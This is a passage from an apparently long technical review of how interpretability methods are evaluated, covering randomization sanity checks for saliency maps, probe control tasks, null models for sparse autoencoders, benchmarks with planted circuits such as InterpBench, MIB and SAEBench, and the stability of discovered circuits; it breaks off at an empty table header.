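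Yona and Greenfeld built such tasks. They added shapes such as a rectangle or an empty circle to MNIST images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. The trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while the maps of networks without that training marked both. The evidence is thin because it consists of example maps without a score, but the right answer in these tasks is known in advance.

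This reply defends the method but not all of its maps. When trained and random networks produce the same map for an ordinary photograph, a user still cannot tell from the map what the trained network learned, even if the map is correct.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found fault with the scoring. One common measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

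(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated static have a covariance of zero, so they score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A "method" that returned fresh static every time would beat every real method on this test. Gradient maps are noisy, and Binder and colleagues argue that this explains some of their success.

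Their second argument is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large. When the next layer's weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated. This argument is weaker when every layer is random,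 though, and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even then.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on an occlusion test, in which they blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, reversing the earlier ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, also did clearly better than the gradient. This does not establish which ranking is right. Blurred patches are unusual inputs too, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and several of these researchers had helped to invent both LRP and the occlusion test.

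Neither reply disputes that a map meant to explain a network should depend on its weights. The scrambling test is still useful as a yes-or-no check on that dependence, and Binder and colleagues recommend using it only in this way. If a map fails, it is not evidence of learning, at least on those images. Passing means very little, since random static would also pass, but researchers still treat it as stronger evidence than it is. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), scrambling an image classifier changed its saliency maps a great deal, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

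### Random labels for probes

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it can learn things that the language model never did. If a probe on a model's activations names the part of speech of 94% of words, perhaps the model represents grammar, or perhaps the probe has memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to separate the two. They give each distinct word a random label and keep it fixed wherever the word occurs, so that "run" might always carry label 12. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, they reason that a probe can score well only through its own capacity to memorise. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

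selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such networks, often did not make them more selective.

A high score on a control task may partly reflect the model as well as the probe, because activations that clearly identify each word make any fixed labelling of words easier to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the researchers question the assumption that all success on the control task belongs to the probe. They extracted parts of speech by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. Their method got 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison,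 although their other tests had suggested the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) do not subtract a control score. They measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises memorising because it takes extra bits. They report that such probes do not need tuning for selectivity.

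Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes in more refined forms. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes on small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. The bracket probes reached 100% with the real labels but stayed at the baseline of about 24% with shuffled ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaps this large are good evidence that the probes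 detect something beyond position.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs need a different null model because nobody supplies the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used five versions of each model:

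- the trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the input;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

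They then scored the features automatically. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from examples that activated it. The model was then given new examples with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for the three random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, and only the version with fresh noise scored near chance. The gap between random and trained versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier result where the same kind of score separated random from trained single-layer networks.

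The descriptions of the random models' features can be correct. Even a random embedding gives the word "serendipitous" the same vector each time it appears, and random layers tend to preserve such patterns. If an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a list D, so that x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of equally few directions from a different list. An SAE can therefore find a direction that responds to "serendipitous", and the description "the word serendipitous" will be accurate. The score measures only how well a description fits a feature, so a high score does not establish that the model learned the feature.

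Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the versions. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which measures how widely the activation spreads. Entropy stays low in random models but grows from early to late layers in trained ones, as expected if later features respond to ideas that many words can express. But the version with fresh noise also had high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. They say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing models that found a considerable advantage for trained models.

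### Freezing parts of a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scrambled the SAE rather than the language model. They first tested whether SAEs recover known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations from them, with about 20 directions active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active, to match the data. A direction counted as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

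They tested four SAE designs. When all the features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version of the test, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

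The recovered features were almost all common ones, which makes the second result less surprising. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that misses the rare features therefore loses little reconstruction accuracy, but it would not help someone find a rare feature, such as one for a hidden trigger. Rarity also does not explain the first result, where no feature was rare. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the ground truth.

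For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a layer halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, where nobody knows the true features. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature contributes to the reconstruction. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
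- **Frozen Encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The headline result is that these baselines match ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three. The interpretability and editing scores belong to the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the probing score to the Frozen Decoder. For BatchTopK with 160 active features, averaged over three runs, the measured scores were:

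| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with the best single feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with the best five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts, from a feature's description, whether a passage activates the feature. Half the test passages do, so guessing gives 0.5. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature most related to a concept, such as sentiment, and guessing again gives 0.5. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance, which is the same problem as in the dead salmon study.

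The editing score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving another. For example, a researcher might replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. A failed training run on another language model, Llama 3 8B, supports this. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. Editing scores on that model are so close to 0.5 that they reveal little about any SAE.

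"Match" is also too strong. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure across three model layers. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Training usually helped, but on some measures it helped much less than we would expect if the scores reflected learned features.

### How much a direction can learn within cosine 0.8

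An obvious objection to the Soft-Frozen Decoder is that a cosine of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning. It corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction d of length 1 at that limit has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose u freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a true feature will be nearly perpendicular to r. By choosing u well, training can raise the cosine between d and that feature from 0.02 to about 0.6.

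Korznikov and colleagues respond by calculating that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but an overlap of 0.6 could be enough for the feature to work. Their experiment with tighter limits is more informative. The table adds the fully frozen version, with starting directions drawn in the same way, and the largest possible overlap with a feature perpendicular to the start.

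| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest overlap | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The objection looks right for editing. The score declines slowly as the limit tightens, then drops from 0.68 to 0.56, not far above the likely floor, once the directions cannot move at all. Small learned movements seem to account for most of the editing performance, so the 0.73 does not show that random directions are good enough for editing. The objection does not hold for probing, where fully frozen directions do as well as soft-frozen ones and come within about 0.05 of the ordinary SAE. The Frozen Decoder, which produced the headline figure of 0.69, comes even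 closer, but its random directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they contain some information about the data.

The same objection applies to the interpretability score of 0.87. In addition, the Soft-Frozen Decoder's encoder, which determines which passages activate a feature, learns without any limit. The Frozen Encoder is a better null model here because what its features respond to is random. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, which is worrying for anyone who presents a few well-described features as evidence. That result is still far below a trained SAE's.

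Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train all three baselines on the same data, score them on the same measures, repeat the runs where feasible, and report the gap on each measure separately.

### Counting null models

A single scrambled model gives a comparison but no indication of how much scrambled models vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

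1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Apply the method to the trained model and record the score.
3. Build B null models and repeat the whole method on each.
4. Count the number k of null models that score at least as well as the trained one.
5. Compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 null models reaches the trained model's score, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 null models, p can be as low as 0.0099. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained model as one of the possible draws and keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few null models are used.

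The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 null models. The first task is classifying sentiment in film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT beat the usual baseline of 50% by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomly reinitialised copies at any layer. A random network still preserves information about which words a review contains, and words such as "terrible" are strong clues to sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probes used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

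For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers stayed above the null. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The test therefore isolates what the trained layers add.

The third task comes from research on whether language models contain a map of the world. A probe predicts the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations for its name. The null models kept the trained embeddings of Pythia 160M and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better. By the final layers this small difference was about 25 standard deviations, evidently because the null models vary so little. The model does learn some geography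 beyond its embeddings, but reporting only the final layer's score would greatly overstate how much the layers contribute.

With a different null model, the geography test would have measured something different. If the null model's embeddings had also been random, the test would have measured everything the model learned, including what is in the embeddings.

| Null model | What a researcher can find out with it |
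|---|---|
| All weights random | Whether training contributed anything beyond the architecture and the input |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Whether the layers add to what the embeddings already contain |
| One block of layers random | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Whether the result depends on particular directions, such as single neurons |
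| Labels shuffled | Whether the activations are related to the labels at all |
| Partly trained model | Whether the result appears early or late in training |

The paper recommends a reporting workflow that includes a null test. Researchers would state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining and what forms an explanation may take, then report how much error remains in the best explanation. They would say whether the evidence singles out one explanation, give the uncertainty across runs and datasets, and name the null models they used. Finally, they would say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Exploratory work is exempt because its purpose is to produce hypotheses.

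The paper argues that these tests can take little compute, and for probes they usually do. Rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the language model, and 20 null models are enough for a single test at the 5% level. Running more tests requires more null models. A researcher who examines all twelve layers of BERT and divides the threshold by twelve needs at least 239 null models before any layer can pass. SAEs take even more compute. Each one that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so fitting a new SAE to each of 20 null models would take ten days on that processor, and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.048.

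## Tests with known answers, and shared benchmarks

Scrambling a network can show that a saliency map has nothing to do with what the classifier learned, but it can't show that any particular map is right. For that, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. Real networks rarely provide one, so researchers create their own. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) describes three ways to do this: have people mark the important regions of each image, generate the data from a process the researchers control, or build a model whose workings they can read.

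Regions that people marked show where a person would look, so an explanation that correctly showed a model relying on the leash would lose points. Generated data has a known relation between inputs and labels, while a readable model has a known computation. The same explanation can pass a test based on one and fail a test based on the other.

### An input that only cancels noise

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, show the problem with two inputs. In its simplest form, s is the quantity to predict and n is unrelated noise:

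x₁ = s + n,  x₂ = n,  y = s.

On its own, x₁ predicts y imperfectly because of the noise, and x₂ doesn't predict y at all. Together they predict y perfectly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The best model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, as large as the weight on x₁, and a method that scores inputs by the size of their weights rates both as equally important, even though x₂ is independent of y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

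In medicine, s might be a marker of a disease and n the difference between men's and women's normal levels of it. A model that corrects for sex makes better diagnoses, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees sex listed as an important input could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

Wilming and colleagues propose that a method should call an input important only if the input and the target are statistically dependent. To test methods against this criterion, they generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal affected the upper left and lower left of the image, and a distractor unrelated to the label affected the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can use the upper right to subtract the distractor from the upper left, which makes the upper right a suppressor. They scored each method by its AUROC,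 the chance that it rates a randomly chosen signal pixel as more important than a randomly chosen other pixel, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, but many of the explanations were not. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle one pixel's values and measure how much the classifier's performance drops. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to perfect.

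These four methods are closely related. Pattern scores each pixel by its covariance with the model's output, and for linear models FIRM and PatternNet are nearly equivalent to it. In the two-input example, Pattern gives x₂ a score of zero, because the covariance of x₂ with x₁ − x₂ is the covariance of n with s, which is zero. An accurate classifier's output closely follows the label, so Pattern measures almost exactly what the answer key records and was almost certain to succeed. Stefan Haufe, one of the four researchers, had also helped to introduce Pattern. On single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored best even though their maps barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. This was possible because the answer key was the same for every image.

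The methods that credit x₂ also have a good defence, because they are true to the model though not to the data. If x₂ rises by one, the model's output falls by one. A method that gives suppressors no credit would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode. Crediting x₂ is correct by the standard of faithfulness, and Pattern's zero is wrong. Wilming and colleagues recognise that an input can influence a model without being related to the target. They worry that people read importance as a fact about the world, and their test measures how far that reading can be trusted.

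### Deleting inputs and retraining

Wilming and colleagues note that researchers often score attributions without known correct answers, by altering or removing inputs and recording the change in the model's output or performance. The grey-patch test works this way, but the classifier has never seen such patches. To deal with this problem, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a version called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, train a new network on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

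The new network has seen the patches in training, but the map was supposed to explain the original network. Suppose either the ears or the muzzle is enough to identify a dog, and the original network used only the ears. A faithful map marks the ears. When they are removed, the new network learns to use the muzzle and its accuracy hardly drops, so the map gets a poor score.

Deletion scores also conflict with the test that Wilming and colleagues propose. If s and n both have a variance of 1, the mean squared errors in the two-input example are easy to work out:

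| Input removed (set to zero) | Error of the original model | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 |

Removing x₂ does harm in both columns, so a map that gives x₂ no credit gets a worse deletion score. The same map scores better on the test with generated images, so no method can do well on both tests.

Software packages such as Quantus and OpenXAI collect many measures of attribution quality, so researchers can run them on a new method without writing their own. This makes results easier to compare. But Moshkovitz and colleagues say the common faithfulness tests disagree with one another, and the packages don't settle which measure to believe when that happens.

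### Transformers with a planted algorithm

To test methods for finding circuits, researchers can build a model whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Anyone who has the program knows what every part of the network does.

Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers whose training forced each to follow a known algorithm. Roughly, swapping a chosen component's activations between two inputs has to change the model's output just as swapping the matching variable would change the algorithm's output. A stricter form of this training produced models that correctly implemented the circuits, but the ordinary form did not.

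A discovery method scores every connection in the network, so researchers can compute an AUROC over connections as Wilming and colleagues did over pixels. In *InterpBench*, a method called ACDC was substantially better at finding the true circuits than two versions of subnetwork probing. It was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of measuring it.

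*InterpBench* presents these models as a minimum standard. It argues that a method won't give faithful results on a large language model if it can't find the circuit in a tiny network that runs a single algorithm. A later benchmark gives some reason to doubt this argument, although it sounds reasonable.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) follows most of the common task framework, including a private test set that competitors can access only by uploading their results to a public leaderboard. The benchmark has two tracks, one for circuits and one for single variables inside a model.

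Circuit scores start from m, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its activations on a different input. If the full model has a gap of 4, the fully replaced one 0 and the circuit 3, then f = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of connections in the circuit, and combine the results in two ways:

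CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

CPR measures how well a circuit does at the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so zero is best. Researchers had been calling both "faithfulness".

The version of EAP-IG that varies the model's inputs did best overall on both measures, but not with the same circuits. On the task of choosing a name, its circuits in Gemma 2 2B got a CPR of 3.20, so their gap was on average about three times the full model's. Since |1 − f| is never smaller than f − 1, the CMD of those circuits must be at least 2.20. The method's published CMD for the same model and task is 0.04, so that score must come from different circuits.

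Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known circuit for choosing names. This allows a comparison that is rarely possible, between CMD on a real model and success at finding a true circuit:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 Small, same task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
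| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Across all ten methods with both scores, the rank correlation between the columns is about zero. Exact patching came last on the known circuit, below random scores, and first on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have scored poorly on the known circuit because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. Without exact patching, the correlation rises to about 0.35, which is still weak. Either CMD is a poor guide to whether a method finds the right connections, or results on planted circuits don't carry over to real models. The known circuit comes from one small artificial model, which is too little evidence to conclude that CMD is a bad measure.

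The variable track instead tests a hypothesis about what a model computes and where it stores the result. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds numbers by carrying the one, and that it stores the carry in a particular place. On 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and on 30 + 47 it is 0. If the researcher is right, copying the supposed carry from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps where the model gives the predicted answer.

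Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations by training on this score, did best. On the task of changing a city's continent in Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 75% across layers, against 66% for selected neurons and 64% for selected SAE features. SAE features were generally no better than neurons. For the carry, every method was at chance on Gemma, and results on Llama 3.1 8B were only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not contain a carry variable. The expected answer is a hypothesis about the model, so a low score could mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis is false.

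A competition built on MIB gives some idea of how widely researchers use it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. The Fragile Families Challenge, by comparison, drew 160 models. The entrants improved on several earlier scores, but no method clearly won for circuits. A method that filters out connections with unstable effects had especially strong CMD scores, and one that averages several existing methods had the best CPR. Many entrants left cells of the results table empty, possibly because they ran out of computing power or time.

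### An audit of SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures, and used it to test more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Most earlier work judged a new design by how well it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight measures despite slightly worse reconstruction. The ranking of designs depends on the measure, and Karvonen and colleagues reject a single combined score because the weights would be arbitrary.

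Two of the five wins came from new measures:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to mix up two concepts, such as profession and gender. Researchers delete the few SAE features most associated with gender and record how much the classifier improves at profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the features most related to one class and checks whether the probe for that class suffers more than the probes for others.

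SAEBench is more widely used than MIB, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its measures, including one added after publication. One check resembled the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, but used features that depend on one another. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions, then tested whether each measure ranked the SAEs by how closely their directions matched the true ones.

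| Measure | Number of SAE features used or deleted | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single known features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

In the synthetic test, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores when 50 or 500 features were deleted. Even at the standard setting of 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma, SCR and TPP scores at 500 deleted features fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. Karvonen and colleagues had mainly reported results for 20 deleted features. Given these problems with SCR, its result for Matryoshka SAEs deserves less weight than the probing result.

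The remaining measures are noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is credible:

|Δ| = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s,

where s is the standard deviation across seeds and 2.78 is the 95% cut-off for five runs. For probing with five features, the threshold is a comfortable 0.012. For TPP with 50 features it is 0.083, when the average score is only 0.094. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores reliably told them apart, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. The scores ranked very different SAEs in broadly similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.44, but for similar SAEs this fell to 0.08. Researchers who propose a small improvement are usually comparing similar SAEs.

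The best measure in the audit was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. This is encouraging because it suggests that part of the problem is too little data. The synthetic test assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, which is also the assumption behind SAEs, so it can't show whether real language models work this way.

### What a benchmark can settle

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, doubt that better benchmarks would solve the main problem. They regard an explanation as a statistic that condenses a complicated function into a few numbers, much as an average condenses a list of incomes. It has an interpretation only if it makes some intuitive idea precise and the link between the two is clear. They argue that a benchmark can test an explanation's properties but generally can't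 establish this link. People choose between the mean and the median by knowing what each one measures and which answers their question, not by comparing them on representative datasets. Attribution methods are all supposed to measure "importance", yet they give very different results, so they can't all be making the same idea precise.

The suppressor example supports this view. The weight of −1 on x₂ correctly describes how the output changes when x₂ rises, and the covariance of zero correctly describes whether x₂ and the output move together. Anyone who builds a benchmark that ranks one above the other has already chosen which of these two questions an explanation should answer.

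The argument is weaker where researchers have already agreed what a number means. For example, statisticians compare different ways of estimating a median from a small sample, though they don't benchmark the median against the mean. Attribution patching similarly estimates the effect of swapping one connection, which researchers can also measure exactly, so a benchmark can show how good the estimate is. Bordt and colleagues accept this kind of role for benchmarks, which they compare to simulation studies in statistics. They also prefer shared benchmarks to the common practice of introducing a new method and the metric used to judge it in the same paper.

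Success on toy models may not carry over to real ones. *Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way, and *InterpBench* acknowledges that each of its models does one small task, whereas a language model does many at once. Scores on real models avoid this problem but are easier to exploit. Two entries in the MIB competition extended DAS with non-linear functions and raised the average score for continents on Llama from 75% to 83% or 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones that the model doesn't contain. A private test set stops competitors from memorising the examples, but not from training a method that computes the variable itself. Control tasks address this problem for probes, and Arad and colleagues call for more controls here too.

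### Five scores instead of one

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers judge SAEs, circuits and other methods by separate standards, often on favourable examples and without simple baselines. They note that several benchmarks, including MIB, SAEBench, RAVEL and AxBench, already examine causal claims, and they propose a common framework with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
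|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of altering the components? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which altering them matters |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, setting or wording? | Overlap between features from separate runs |
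| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them and kept with them alone |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people understand the model? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's output |

Suppose a model picks the right name in 90% of sentences. Its accuracy falls to 30% with the circuit switched off and to 72% with everything else switched off. Necessity is then 1 − 30/90, or 0.67, and sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.80. Barez and colleagues would compare both with the scores for random sets of components of the same size.

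These measures can still miss a mechanism. If two components can each do the job alone, switching off either one changes nothing, so both get a necessity score of zero. The suggested measure of attribution faithfulness has a similar problem. Exact patching would get a perfect score because its importance scores are the measured effects, yet it came last on the known circuit in MIB. Tests on planted circuits would therefore be a useful addition to the framework.

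Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers first settle on the behaviour and the criteria for success, then choose baselines such as random directions and single neurons, and run the method with several seeds and settings. Researchers would then report all five dimensions, including the failures. Barez and colleagues admit that this could take too many resources for large studies, especially the experiments with people, and that a method may do well on one task and badly on another. They also have no principled threshold for a pass, so researchers would still have to decide whether a sufficiency of 0.80 is good enough.

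## Repeated runs, replications and conflicting results

Researchers can run some checks on an explanation without knowing the correct one. They can rerun a method with a new random seed or slightly different data, apply a second method to the same model, or retest another group's published finding. Agreement in these checks does not make an explanation true. An edge detector, for example, draws the same outline of an image every time but reveals nothing about the network. Disagreement is more informative. If two runs produce circuits that have little in common, and each is presented as "the" circuit for a behaviour, at least one of those descriptions is wrong.

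### Circuits from resampled sentences

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how far the circuits found by EAP-IG and related methods depend on the example sentences. These methods score every connection in a network on each example, average the scores and keep the connections that score highest. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, so that some sentences appeared more than once and others dropped out, and reran the whole procedure each time. They measured the overlap of two circuits A and B as

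J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

Across three small language models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 of them, which is more than the figure might suggest. Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 18 shared connections out of 20, but they stress that this threshold is tentative. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. A new dataset should disturb the scores about as much as a resampled one of the same size, so sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the 0.56.

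Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exactly measured effect of each connection had a standard deviation across inputs that was often about half its mean. With the faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A connection may matter for some sentences and not for others, so variation between inputs is not in itself a fault. Averaging also removes much of it. With 100 sentences, a standard deviation as large as the mean leaves a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But the last step uses these averages to keep or drop each connection, so a small change in the averages can change the result for many borderline connections.

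Settings can matter more than the data. In one task, a language model must complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The table shows four circuits that the same version of EAP-IG found for this task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. "Error" is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last column is calculated from the published sizes and overlaps.

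| How scores are combined | What replaces a removed activation | Connections | Error | Overlap with the first circuit | Connections shared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
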